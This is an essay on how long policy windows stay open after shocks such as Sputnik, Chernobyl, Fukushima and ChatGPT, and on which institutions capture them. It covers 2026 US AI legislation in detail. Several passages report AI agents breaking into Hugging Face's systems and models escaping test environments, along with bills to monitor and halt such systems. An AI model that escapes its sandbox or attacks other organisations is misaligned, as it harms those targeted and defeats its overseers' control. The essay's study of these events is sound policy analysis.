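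Without ChatGPT, the EU would very probably still have passed an AI Act, and the act would probably have covered general-purpose AI in some form. The separate tier for the most powerful models more likely resulted from the shock, since the Council's 2022 text had organised its rules around high-risk uses. China would have had its deep synthesis rules in any case and seems likely to have extended them to chatbots once Chinese companies released some. Italy's Garante had held its legal power for years, but it would have had little reason to investigate a product that few Italians used.

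Measures that governments had begun before ChatGPT's release therefore tended to have more legal force than those they began afterwards. The comparison covers only a few governments, and the EU and China generally regulate technology more readily than the United States. The state laws are also an exception, since Wiener did not publish his first outline until September 2023. But they took two more years to pass, and by then legislators were reacting to newer models and to each other's bills as much as to ChatGPT.

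ChatGPT's effect also cannot be separated from the effects of the events that soon followed. Microsoft's search chatbot made headlines in February 2023 for messages professing love to a reporter, GPT-4 came out in March, and the open letters appeared that spring. If OpenAI had released GPT-4 first, behind a waiting list, attention might have risen more slowly and without an obvious starting date.

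Public attention played no part in one of the most important American measures on AI. On October 7, 2022, eight weeks before ChatGPT's release, the Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Officials had prepared the controls under existing export law, and few voters had heard of the chips.

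## Whether a second shock reopens a window

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Over the next five months, members of Congress proposed the strictest federal bills on frontier AI so far, but Congress had passed none of them by early December.

A first shock might speed up the response to a second, because it leaves behind agencies, drafts and officials who know the subject. It might also slow the response, because legislators have heard the warnings before and the companies that would pay for new rules have had time to organise. Downs's account of attention is consistent with both effects, since it includes programmes that last and a public that gets bored. Nuclear power, which has had three famous accidents, is the best place to start.

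### Chernobyl and the treaties of 1986

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on April 26, 1986, and the Soviet government did not tell its neighbours. On April 28, workers at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden detected radiation that had not come from their own reactors, and Moscow admitted the accident that evening. Fallout reached much of Europe, and the Soviet authorities evacuated about 116,000 people.

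Before the Chernobyl explosion, no general treaty required a country to warn others of a nuclear accident. On September 26, 1986, five months after the explosion, governments adopted two conventions at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), to which both superpowers belonged. One requires a country to report any accident that could spread significant radiation across a border. The other sets out how countries can request and provide help. Both were in force by February 1987.

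The IAEA made this speed possible. During the Cold War, governments could have argued for months over who should host the talks and whom to invite, but the Soviet Union was already a member of the agency and knew its procedures. The IAEA also employed nuclear engineers and lawyers who could draft treaties. After Three Mile Island, it had asked experts to write voluntary guidelines on emergency assistance and on sharing information about radiation that crosses borders, which it published in 1984 and 1985. In the summer of 1986, negotiators used these guidelines to write both conventions in about four weeks.

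This is good evidence that a first shock can speed up the response to a second. Chernobyl was far worse than Three Mile Island, so governments might have agreed on something without the guidelines, but probably not in five months. The 1997 treaty banning landmines took 14 months, even though its sponsors bypassed the usual UN process to save time.

The conventions also required little of governments. They cover what governments do after an accident and set no rules for building or running a reactor. Governments did not adopt a treaty on reactor safety itself until 1994, and that treaty relies on countries reviewing each other's reports.

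Plant operators took longer to act than governments. Utility executives from around the world met in Paris in 1987 and founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow in May 1989. Its main method, confidential visits by engineers from other companies, came from INPO, the American inspection body. But WANO's inspections were voluntary at first, and it lacked the financial pressure that had made the American model work, because it had no insurer to charge badly run plants more.

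In the United States, the earlier reforms became a reason to do less after Chernobyl. The NRC concluded in 1989 that the accident required no immediate changes to its rules. It had good arguments, since the Soviet reactor had a very different design and the NRC had already tightened training and emergency planning after 1979. But a regulator that has just finished one set of reforms will be inclined to think they were enough.

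### Fukushima

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. The accident and Chernobyl share the highest rating on the international scale. The IAEA had 25 more years of experience than in 1986 and two conventions in force, so if institutions alone determined the response, it should have been at least as strong as the response to Chernobyl.

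The international response to the Fukushima accident was weaker than the response to Chernobyl. In September 2011, the IAEA's members endorsed a non-binding action plan. Switzerland later proposed amending the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety to require safety improvements to old reactors as well as new ones. The United States and Russia opposed the amendment, and in February 2015 the treaty's members adopted a non-binding declaration instead.

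Most of the fallout landed in Japan or the Pacific, so few other governments had to explain to frightened citizens why nobody had warned them. Governments had also already signed the easy agreements. They still had to decide who should pay to upgrade old plants, and the 1986 conventions had not made that decision any easier.

Some national governments did much more. Japan replaced its nuclear regulator. Germany closed eight reactors and set a deadline of 2022 for the rest, and its parliament approved the plan less than four months after the accident. An earlier German government had passed a phase-out law in 2002, and Chancellor Angela Merkel had extended the plants' lives the previous autumn, so she could return to roughly the old schedule without designing a new policy. In both 1986 and 2011, the fastest measures were already written and faced little effective opposition.

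### From the Hugging Face break-in to the midterms

AI had no equivalent of the IAEA in 2026. The closest body in the United States was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the AI safety institute, which still depended on companies' cooperation.

Before July, the White House had already drafted an order on AI safety, partly because of Mythos, according to Scientific American's *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*. Mythos is an Anthropic model so good at hacking that the company called it too dangerous to release to the public. Trump dropped the first version of the order after companies complained. The order he signed in June asked them for a month's early access to advanced models instead of 90 days, as Defense One reported in *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

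Mythos also helped produce the bill that Congress had ready in July. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had spent months looking for a Democrat to support a law overriding state AI rules. LawAI, a legal research institute, writes that he persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, who cited Mythos as her reason. Their June draft would have written existing federal AI programmes into law and overridden state laws for three years (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026).

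On July 23, in the week the break-in became news, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, a shorter bill based on that draft. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored it. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), sponsor Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cited the break-in as the kind of incident companies should have to disclose. Another sponsor, Scott Peters, warned that "the window to get AI policy right is closing".

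The same month, employees of leading AI companies published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to pace automated AI research. More than 1,300 people signed, including some chief executives, according to Rep. Whitesides's office. A bill written in response would have CAISI monitor how well AI systems can develop their successors.

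In early September 2026, Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned and wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives". On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed the same day and matched Amodei's promise to give outside evaluators access. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis endorsed the call but made no such promise. Later that month, OpenAI briefly paused training of its most capable models.

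Coxon's resignation seems to have moved some senators more than the break-in had. Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, was negotiating a safety bill with the Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune, the Senate majority leader. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) cites people familiar with the talks who said the resignation was the main motive. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, was more concerned with the break-in and began an investigation of OpenAI. The comparison may understate the break-in's effect, because Congress spends most of August away from Washington. A researcher's warning about losing control of AI was also easier to believe once AI agents had attacked another company.

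Congress then left to campaign, and NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) reported in mid-September that most members would be away until after the November election. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17. In the Senate, Republicans blocked attempts to fast-track two safety bills.

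The White House preferred a voluntary agreement. On September 29, two weeks after calling the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax, Trump signed an accord with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia. It commits the companies to internal controls and independent auditors, and an independent committee will review the auditors' findings.

### The FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts

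After the election, Democrats returned with stronger proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main ones. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sponsors | Trahan (Democrat) | Senator Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
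| Who checks the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Federal safety standards | None that bind | Approval needed before release | Models must meet them |
| Stronger state laws | Survive | Survive | Survive |
| Status in early December | Summary published November 19 | Introduced December 3 | Discussion draft |

The July version of the FRONTIER Act already included an emergency power that would have let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development or use if the model posed an imminent risk of catastrophe, according to FAI, a technology think tank. All developers of frontier models would have had to publish reports on their models and disclose serious incidents, and the biggest spenders would have faced stricter outside checks.

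The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would allow CAISI to make companies limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and keep humans involved in developing them, which would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. It would also make developers liable for harm their models cause to third parties by acting without instructions.

Supporters of pre-emption have also lost ground across the bills. The House's 2025 provision would have blocked most state AI laws for ten years, and the June draft would have blocked them for three. The July bill limited pre-emption to rules on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that Trahan's revision would let states keep any law that protects people more than the federal one.

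The FRONTIER Act may lose its Republican support because of this change. Obernolte was not a sponsor of the revised version in early December, although Trahan said they were still talking. But not every Republican evidently insists on pre-emption. In the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Maloy, the only Republican behind any of the three bills, praised the SAFE AI Act for leaving room for "Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own".

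### The dispute over self-regulation

Supporters of the bills argue that companies cannot be trusted to police themselves. Jacobs pointed to models that had escaped their test environments and hacked other companies. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Senator Adam Schiff (2026) compared AI with social media, which he thinks Congress failed to regulate in time.

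Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, agreed that AI was serious but thought the companies should deal with it. "If they want to slow it down, they should," he said. He opposed a government moratorium because he expected China to overtake the United States during one.

Johnson's argument about China applies to voluntary slowdowns too, because they would delay American companies just as much as mandatory ones would. A company that slows down alone also loses ground to its American rivals, and companies that slow down together may violate antitrust law. Within a week of Amodei's essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies had violated it by coordinating. The claim may fail, but the companies cannot remove the legal risk themselves, as Congress could.

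Another group of critics suspects that AI companies want a law that suits them. They worry about *regulatory capture*, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. In October, *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it could make dangerous releases even harder to stop. He feared that Congress would pass a weak law and then consider the matter closed.

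The federal regulator does not exist yet, so the charge of capture is a prediction. It is reasonable, given that the gas industry helped pay for the fracking registry and shape the disclosure laws around it. But the SAFE AI and MONITOR Acts are hard to explain as the work of AI companies, because both would give the government far more power over them than Anthropic's draft would.

### What the 2026 response took from 2023

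Much of the 2026 response reused ideas and institutions from the years after ChatGPT. Both the SAFE AI Act and the bill responding to the employees' letter would give new work to CAISI, which dates from 2023. The July FRONTIER Act applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), the same threshold as in Biden's 2023 order. Schiff's licensing system resembles what Altman suggested to senators in May 2023. The September accord repeats the method of the 2023 company commitments but adds outside auditors.

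State laws kept some of these ideas in use after federal interest faded. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the June draft with California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act and finds only a few notable differences in their definitions. California also returned to ideas from SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed in 2024. In September 2026 he signed SB 813, under which the state will approve independent organisations to assess frontier models. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down, and although SB 813 leaves this out, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed such a "kill switch" in Congress.

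Drafting was therefore much faster the second time. After ChatGPT, senators took nine months to outline a licensing law. In 2026, a detailed bill appeared in the same week as news of the break-in, and two more proposals followed within five months. The new provisions, such as limits on how fast capabilities may grow, came last.

Adoption was no faster, and some evidence suggests that the first shock made it harder. Biden's order had become a target for Republicans. The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (June 2026) asked companies to cooperate on safety but still criticized the previous administration's "bureaucratic constraints." CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* also describes a dramatic shift in politics since 2023, when safety was a priority for many governments.

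Opponents had also organised. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, claimed that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. The estimate rests on the association's own assumptions, and most of it is extra tax revenue expected from faster AI adoption. The association also asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law in May 2026, but he signed it. Industry complaints did weaken Trump's June order.

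There is less evidence of fatigue. In ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026), Senator Rick Scott of Florida listed things Congress had failed to do, such as balancing the budget, and asked, "So you think we're going to get AI done?" His complaint was about Congress and might have applied to any subject. The small number of Americans who named technology as the country's main problem in September isn't evidence of fatigue either, because few had named it before. Opposition from Trump and Johnson explains the lack of a federal law in 2026 better than fatigue does.

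### What the next Congress will decide

Bills that Congress has not passed expire when its term ends in early January, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs. Democrats will then control the House. NPR reported in September that they seemed ready to wait until then, so some of the autumn's delay was a choice and not a sign that the window was closing. They may get a stronger law by waiting, but Trump can still veto it, and nobody knows how much attention AI will be getting when they vote.

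It is also too early to call the 2026 response slower than the one in 2023. Biden signed his order 11 months after ChatGPT's release, and fewer than five months had passed between the break-in and early December. No one can yet separate the effects of Mythos, the break-in and Coxon's resignation, because different politicians cited different events as their reason for acting.

The September accord will be tested sooner, because the White House has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. If the SAFE AI Act became law, the commerce secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately, but most of the other requirements would start 18 months after enactment. Even if Trump signed it in January 2027, they would not apply until the middle of 2028.

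## How quickly windows close

President Eisenhower signed the National Defense Education Act 333 days after the launch of Sputnik, and President Biden signed his executive order on AI 334 days after the release of ChatGPT. The similar timing is a coincidence. The education act was the last major law prompted by Sputnik, while Biden's order came near the start of the American response to ChatGPT and lasted less than 15 months.

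People who ask how long a window stays open may mean any of four things. The first is how fast attention falls after its peak. The second is the time until the first executive act, meaning the first formal decision by a president, minister or agency, even if it only orders an inquiry. The third is the time until the first binding statute. The fourth is the time until closure, meaning the last new measure that traces back to the shock.

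Nobody measured attention to all five shocks in the same way, so the table covers only the other three clocks. It counts the earliest act or law in any country.

| Shock | First executive act | First binding statute | Last new measure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sputnik (October 4, 1957) | 35 days: Pentagon lets the Army launch a satellite | 298 days: Space Act | 333 days: National Defense Education Act |
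| Three Mile Island (March 28, 1979) | 2 weeks: Carter appoints the Kemeny Commission | About 17 months: NRC rule on emergency plans (a regulation) | About 17 months: the same rule |
| Dolly (February 23, 1997) | 1 day: Clinton asks for a report | About 7 months: California's ban | 8 years: UN declaration |
| *Gasland* (June 2010) | 10 months: state regulators launch FracFocus | 12 months: Texas disclosure law | At least 4.5 years: New York's ban |
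| ChatGPT (November 30, 2022) | 120 days: Italy's order | 20 months: EU AI Act | At least 3 years: New York's RAISE Act |

The Sputnik row omits the short clause that Congress passed for ARPA. The Three Mile Island row lists a regulation in the statute column because the NRC could already bind utilities without a new law.

Executive acts came first in every case, but a quick executive act poorly predicts what will follow. Clinton could ask for a report on cloning within a day because the request committed nobody to anything, and no federal ban followed. Sputnik's window closed soonest, yet it produced the most federal legislation. Dolly's window lasted eight years, partly because governments kept failing to agree, so a long window may reflect an unsettled dispute.

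### A simple model of fading attention

Suppose that attention to an issue jumps to a peak and that the extra attention then halves at regular intervals:

A(t) = B + (P − B) × 2<sup>−t/h</sup>

Here t is the time since the peak, and A(t) is the attention the issue gets at that time, measured, for example, by its share of front-page stories. P is attention at the peak, and B is the baseline to which it eventually returns. P − B is the extra attention the shock brought, and the half-life h is the time it takes for half of that extra attention to disappear.

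If attention peaks at 20% against a baseline of 2%, and the excess halves every three months, attention falls to 11% after three months, 6.5% after six and about 3.4% after 11, when 92% of the excess has gone. These values are assumptions and don't describe Sputnik or ChatGPT. But if they are roughly right, a legislature could move fast, passing a law within a year, and still act after most of the extra attention has gone.

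How long the window stays open depends more on the half-life of attention than on the height of the peak. If legislators take up an issue only while it fills at least 5% of front pages, they have just under eight months in this example. Doubling the extra attention at the peak would give them three more months, but doubling the half-life would give them almost eight more.

Further events also keep attention higher for longer. If a second event in month three added 10 percentage points, which then faded at the same rate, attention in month 11 would be about 5% instead of 3.4%. Sputnik had two follow-ups within about two months, Sputnik 2 and the Vanguard explosion.

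### How fast attention fades in practice

Attention to a single event usually drops much faster than in this example. *A two-phase model of collective memory decay with a dynamical switching point* (Igarashi, Okada and colleagues, 2022) tracked daily views of English Wikipedia articles on 8,684 deaths of notable people and 237 earthquakes, plane crashes, mass murders and terrorist attacks between 2015 and 2020. The model divides readers into two groups, one with a passing interest and one with a lasting interest. Views from the first group fell by about a third each day, a half-life of less than two days. From about day 10 or 11, the second group accounted for most of the views in all five categories.

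Views from the second group follow a power law, which has no fixed half-life. With the typical exponent that Igarashi and colleagues found, about 0.3, these views halve only when the time since the peak grows tenfold, for example from day 11 to day 110. A model with one half-life therefore can't describe both the first week and the following months well. (Another formula fitted the deaths and mass murders slightly better, but it also has a fast start and a slow tail.)

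The number of deaths seems to affect the peak of attention more than its half-life. García-Gavilanes, Tsvetkova and Yasseri (2016), in *Dynamics and Biases of Online Attention*, studied views of Wikipedia articles about plane crashes, 206 in English and 80 in Spanish. Attention fell quickly at first, and this phase typically lasted three to ten days regardless of how many people had died. Deadlier crashes had higher peaks, though in English only above about 40 deaths. The model of how attention declined fitted worst where news such as the discovery of a black box revived interest.

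How high attention to a hurricane peaks is also separate from how long it lasts. *Hurricanes and hashtags* (Arnold, Dewhurst and colleagues, 2020) counted hashtags in a 10% sample of tweets from 2009 to 2019 and found that a storm typically got 90% of its attention within one to four days. Hurricane Harvey took 15 days to reach that share, and Hurricane Maria took 175. Maria had the lowest peak of the eight most damaging storms, but it killed more than 3,000 people in an emergency that went on for months.

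News coverage lasts a little longer. Lugos and Gruppi (2026), in *Tracking the Temporal Dynamics of News Coverage of Catastrophic and Violent Events*, collected 126,602 articles from the weeks around 12 American disasters and attacks. Coverage peaked on the fifth day and returned to their baseline after the tenth. The term "baseline" overstates the drop, because this level was still about a third of the peak. It is about 3% of articles a day, roughly what each day would get if coverage were spread evenly over the 38 days of the study. In stories about attacks, the word "legislation" became prominent only around day 30.

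Some events hold attention because the harm continues. Pew Research Center's *100 Days of Gushing Oil* described most disasters as "one week wonders", but the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico filled 22% of American news space for 100 days. ChatGPT held attention more like the spill than like a plane crash, because people kept using it and companies kept releasing new models.

These studies mostly measure attention to an event, not to the issue behind it. A person who stops reading about a shooting after a week may follow the argument over gun laws for months. Attention to an article could therefore have a half-life of two days while attention to the issue has a much longer one, though probably not one of several years.

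### What legislatures do after the peak

Officials' attention lags behind the news and seems to last longer. In *The non-linear effect of information on political attention*, Walgrave, Boydstun and colleagues (2017) compared 31,034 front-page stories in the *New York Times* with 15,435 congressional hearings from 1996 to 2006. They looked for "media storms", in which coverage of a subject rose by at least 150% in a week, filled at least a fifth of the front page and lasted a week or more. During a storm, each extra story led to a larger increase in hearings than at other times.

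Congress generally needs a few weeks to arrange a hearing, so many hearings take place after news coverage has moved to other subjects. Walgrave and colleagues also found that hearings on a subject made further hearings on it more likely a month later and a year later, although the yearly link may partly reflect the congressional calendar. They couldn't rule out that hearings also influenced the news, since hearings generate coverage, but the effect of news on hearings looked stronger.

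Over longer periods, the lag can be much greater. Peters and Hogwood compared changes to federal organisations with Gallup's polls on the country's most important problem. The changes peaked in the same decade as public salience in seven of 12 policy areas, and in the following decade in four. But data grouped by decade can't show whether the usual delay is 11 months or nine years.

Legislative activity can increase without any legislator changing their vote. In *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy*, Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2019) compared states that had a mass shooting with those that didn't. Legislatures considered 15% more gun bills in the year after a shooting, according to Poliquin, who says the team identified more than 20,000 bills and nearly 3,200 enacted laws. In Republican-controlled legislatures, the number of laws loosening gun restrictions doubled. The researchers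 found no significant increase in laws tightening restrictions, even in Democratic-controlled legislatures.

Chen and Kappelman (2025), in *Are Politicians Responsive to Mass Shootings?*, estimated the positions of 14,585 state legislators from their votes on gun bills between 2011 and 2022. On average, a mass shooting in a legislator's own district had almost no effect on their position. Only 90 legislators had a shooting in their district, but the estimate is precise enough to rule out all but fairly small effects. Some shootings may have moved legislators everywhere at once, which a comparison between districts would miss. After the Sandy Hook school shooting in 2012, two local Republicans in Connecticut did help pass a strict gun law.

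The two gun studies suggest that a shock mostly gives an existing majority an occasion to pass laws it already wanted. The states' differing cloning laws fit this pattern.

Countries don't reliably reform after disasters. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) compared the disasters that struck 85 countries between 2007 and 2011 with changes in those countries' disaster policies up to 2015. About three-quarters of the countries reported progress, but those with unusually frequent or severe disasters did not report more than the rest. The measure is crude, because governments graded themselves on a five-point scale. The study's advantage over histories of famous accidents is that it includes disasters that changed nothing.

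### What carries a law when attention has gone

Birkland credits public outrage over the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of March 1989 with ending a 14-year deadlock in Congress over oil spill legislation. But the Oil Pollution Act did not become law until August 1990, 17 months after the spill, so something other than outrage had to keep the bill moving for most of that time.

How quickly a window closes depends partly on legislative procedure. Eisenhower sent Congress his education proposals 115 days after Sputnik and asked for a space agency after 180. From then on, both bills had sponsors, committees and a good reason to finish before the congressional term ended. The EU's negotiators were in a similar position in late 2023, with a bill that was already two years old and European elections due the following June. The critical period for a statute is probably the first few months, when supporters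 can still use public attention to get a bill onto the schedule.

People with something to gain also keep a measure going. Universities wanted the fellowships in the 1958 education act whether or not anyone still worried about satellites. After Three Mile Island, utilities had a similar motive because the NRC had paused licensing. A persistent sponsor can do the same, as Scott Wiener did with his AI bill in California.

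A bill that survives may still be weakened, because its opponents are among the people who follow it through the later stages. The maximum fine in New York's RAISE Act, for example, fell by 90 percent between passage and signature.

### Why windows close

A window can close while attention is still high. The Senate blocked the cloning ban in February 1998, while Richard Seed was still in the news, and the next big vote came more than three years later. Commons Library, a website for campaigners, has a summary of Kingdon's book that lists a reason that fits this case: "No single alternative emerges". A failed vote can then make further action less likely, because leaders are reluctant to spend scarce time on a bill that has already lost.

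A window may also close because officials appear to have dealt with the problem. Senator Feinstein cited two stopgaps, both weaker than a statute, to argue against hurrying a cloning ban. Supporters of a strong law therefore take a risk when they welcome a weak measure as a first step, because opponents can argue that it is enough.

Other events compete for the same committee time. Chatham House, a British research institute, lists new crises among the things that close a policy window, along with shifting attention and interests becoming entrenched again. The US House passed its broad cloning ban six weeks before the attacks of September 11, 2001, which then dominated the Senate's agenda that autumn. The attacks surely delayed the bill, but they probably didn't cause its failure, because the Senate was still deadlocked the following year.

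Elections are the easiest cause of closure to plan for, since everyone knows the dates. The 2010 midterms ended what little chance the federal fracking bill had, and the 2024 election doomed Biden's order on AI. But elections can also open windows, which is what sponsors of the AI bills were hoping for in late 2026.

Downs expected the public to lose interest as it learned the drawbacks of a solution. In these cases, organised groups and governments often noticed the drawbacks first. Carter saw them when he refused to give up nuclear power after Three Mile Island, and France, Germany and Italy saw them late in the EU's talks on AI models.

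Opponents who are already organised can close a window in less than a year. A Republican legislator in California told Chen and Kappelman that the party had issued a warning after a mass shooting in the legislator's district: every tweet about gun control would cost a million dollars in defending the seat at the next election. The researchers couldn't confirm the threat, but found that the legislator posted nothing about any gun proposal for 181 days.

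Most of these causes can close a window while the public is still paying attention, so even a perfect measurement of the half-life would not be enough to predict when that will happen. It would be more useful for estimating how long supporters have to get a bill started.

### Weaknesses of the comparison

Five famous cases can't provide an average. They are famous partly because governments responded to them or were expected to, and a list of all salience shocks would include many that drew no response. The table also favours recent shocks with worldwide effects. Dozens of governments reacted to ChatGPT, so at least one was likely to act early, whereas the Sputnik row covers only the United States. If the table counted only major new statutes from Congress, Sputnik would be the only one of the five with an entry.

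The starting dates involve some choice too. *Gasland* premiered at the Sundance festival in January 2010, and counting from that date would add five months to every figure in its row.

Hindsight affects the last column most. Counting the NRC's 1987 change to its emergency-planning rule would lengthen the window after Three Mile Island to eight years. Counting New York's 2024 extension of its fracking ban would lengthen the window after *Gasland* to 14 years. A strict reader could also remove New York's ban from the *Gasland* row, since the state's moratorium predated the film.

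The policy window that ChatGPT opened may still be open. If Congress passes one of the AI bills from late 2026, attributing it to ChatGPT would make that window more than four years long, while attributing it to the Hugging Face break-in would add a separate shock to the table.

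## Which institutions capture a window

A policy window can produce a new space agency, a stricter regulator or a website run by state officials. An institution *captures* the window when its proposal, mandate or rules come out of it. Several institutions can capture parts of the same window, as the NRC and INPO did after Three Mile Island.

Capturing a window is different from regulatory capture. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, whose definition appears in The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, define regulatory capture as regulation that consistently or repeatedly favours the industry over the public "by the intent and action of the industry itself". New York's environmental department captured a window in December 2014, when it announced the state's fracking ban. This was not regulatory capture, because the ban prohibited the gas companies' main method.

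The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) before Three Mile Island is a less certain example of an industry capturing a regulator without an open policy window. Some of the NRC's senior staff favoured the industry, but they had worked at the Atomic Energy Commission when its job included promoting nuclear power. The industry may not have had to do anything to win their support.

### Winners by type

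The winners in the five cases include existing agencies, new agencies, temporary commissions, an industry body, states and towns, and international organisations. This table shows what some of them had when the shock came:

| Type | Body and shock | Legal authority | Staff | Draft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Existing agency | NRC, Three Mile Island | Yes | Yes | For some rules |
| Existing agency | Cyberspace Administration of China, ChatGPT | Yes | Yes | Yes |
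| Existing agency | Italy's Garante, ChatGPT | Yes | Yes | Needed none |
| New agency | NASA, Sputnik | No | NACA's | No |
| New agency | British AI Safety Institute, ChatGPT | No | No | No |
| Temporary commission | Kemeny Commission, Three Mile Island | No | No | No |
| Industry body | INPO, Three Mile Island | No | No | No |
| State | California, Dolly | Yes | Yes | No |
| State | New York, *Gasland* | Yes | Yes | Moratorium in force |
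| International organisation | UNESCO, Dolly | Only for declarations | Yes | Yes |
| International organisation | Council of Europe, Dolly | Only over members that ratify | Yes | Yes |

Existing agencies were the quickest to impose binding rules on AI. Italy's Garante acted four months after ChatGPT's release, and the Chinese regulator acted a little over seven months after it. Neither needed a new statute.

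Temporary commissions often come first, because a president can appoint one with a signature, but they depend on other institutions to act on their recommendations. The NRC carried out much of what the Kemeny Commission proposed. Congress never passed the cloning law that the bioethics commission recommended, though California passed a similar one.

States can legislate on almost anything that federal law leaves open, but they are often short of staff. According to Tech Policy Press' *The Tech Money Machine*, many state legislators have only one or two staff members and depend on lobbyists for basic information. The Markup, a news site, counted 445 lobbyists and firms representing large technology companies in the 31 states that debated privacy bills in 2021 and 2022. Outsiders therefore often draft the bills, as with the model bill on fracking disclosure that ExxonMobil sponsored. Towns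 depend on their state for authority, which is why Denton's fracking ban lasted only seven months.

International organisations did best when they could add a new subject to existing work. Ulnicane's *Governance fix?* examines the first international initiatives on generative AI: a G7 process begun in Hiroshima, reports by the OECD and Britain's summit. The G7 and the OECD had existed for decades.

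### Authority, staff and a draft

The institution that captures a window is often one that already has legal authority, staff and a draft. Attention usually fades within months, and a body without authority may have to wait for a statute, while one without staff has to hire people before it can write or enforce anything. The IAEA's quick response to Chernobyl, which is not one of the five cases, also fits this pattern.

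The rule also explains why federal agencies failed to capture the window on fracking. The EPA and the Bureau of Land Management both had staff, and the bureau had a finished regulation, but their legal authority was missing or in dispute.

The Air Force does not fit the rule. In late 1957 it had missiles, a large staff and plans for a space programme, but the defence secretary did not want one service to take over. NACA had less to offer but worried fewer people. The rule should therefore also require that the decision-maker find the organisation acceptable. Kingdon requires this of proposals, and it seems to apply to organisations as well.

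Chatham House similarly lists existing coordination procedures among the conditions for a crisis to lead to effective governance, along with the legitimacy of whoever has authority, how people frame the incident, and whether the main actors' incentives align.

### What NASA, INPO and the safety institutes inherited

New bodies have no authority, staff or draft before they are created, but NASA, INPO and the AI safety institutes all took over something from older organisations.

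NASA inherited the most, absorbing the whole of NACA, with about 8,000 employees and three large laboratories. NACA had no authority to run a space programme, and its lawyer wrote his bill only after Sputnik, but this was early enough because the White House had not begun its own. A draft apparently needs to exist before decision-makers start writing, which may be months after the shock. Kingdon's requirement is stricter, since his policy entrepreneurs have their proposals ready before the shock.

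INPO had no legal authority. The utilities gave it money and lent it inspectors. Its first president, Eugene Wilkinson, had commanded the first nuclear-powered submarine, so he knew how the navy trained and inspected its reactor crews. INPO's power came from the insurance costs that a bad rating could bring and from the utilities' fear of the NRC. An industry body can evidently work without legal authority if it can punish members in another way, but INPO's threats would have been weaker without a government regulator behind them.

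The British AI Safety Institute inherited a taskforce and the prime minister's support, and the American one had NIST's backing, but neither received legal power over AI companies. *From Turing to Tomorrow* points out that Britain, unlike the EU, chose not to regulate the development of frontier AI. The government elected in 2024 promised such regulation, but its AI bill had slipped into 2026, according to Policy Connect. Chatham House (2026) calls on governments to give such institutes a formal mandate to respond to crises, because their present role is mostly to advise and monitor.

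An institution's authority therefore seems to affect what it can do after capturing a window more than whether it captures one. The safety institutes needed companies' cooperation, while the Garante could give OpenAI orders.

The rule is still a hypothesis, and it comes from the same famous cases that appear to support it. The AI bills of late 2026 are a fairer test because nobody knows the outcome. CAISI, the former American safety institute, already has staff and belongs to the Commerce Department, where all three main bills would put the new regulator. If Congress passes one of them, the rule implies that CAISI is more likely to get the role than an entirely new agency of the kind Sam Altman suggested in 2023.

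### Who and what moved AI policy

The rule explains which body can act but not which arguments persuade it. Schiff studied those arguments in the 63 federal AI documents he collected from the years before ChatGPT. He coded more than 4,100 paragraphs by hand. Innovation came up in 59 of the documents, ethics in 57 and rivalry between countries in 37.

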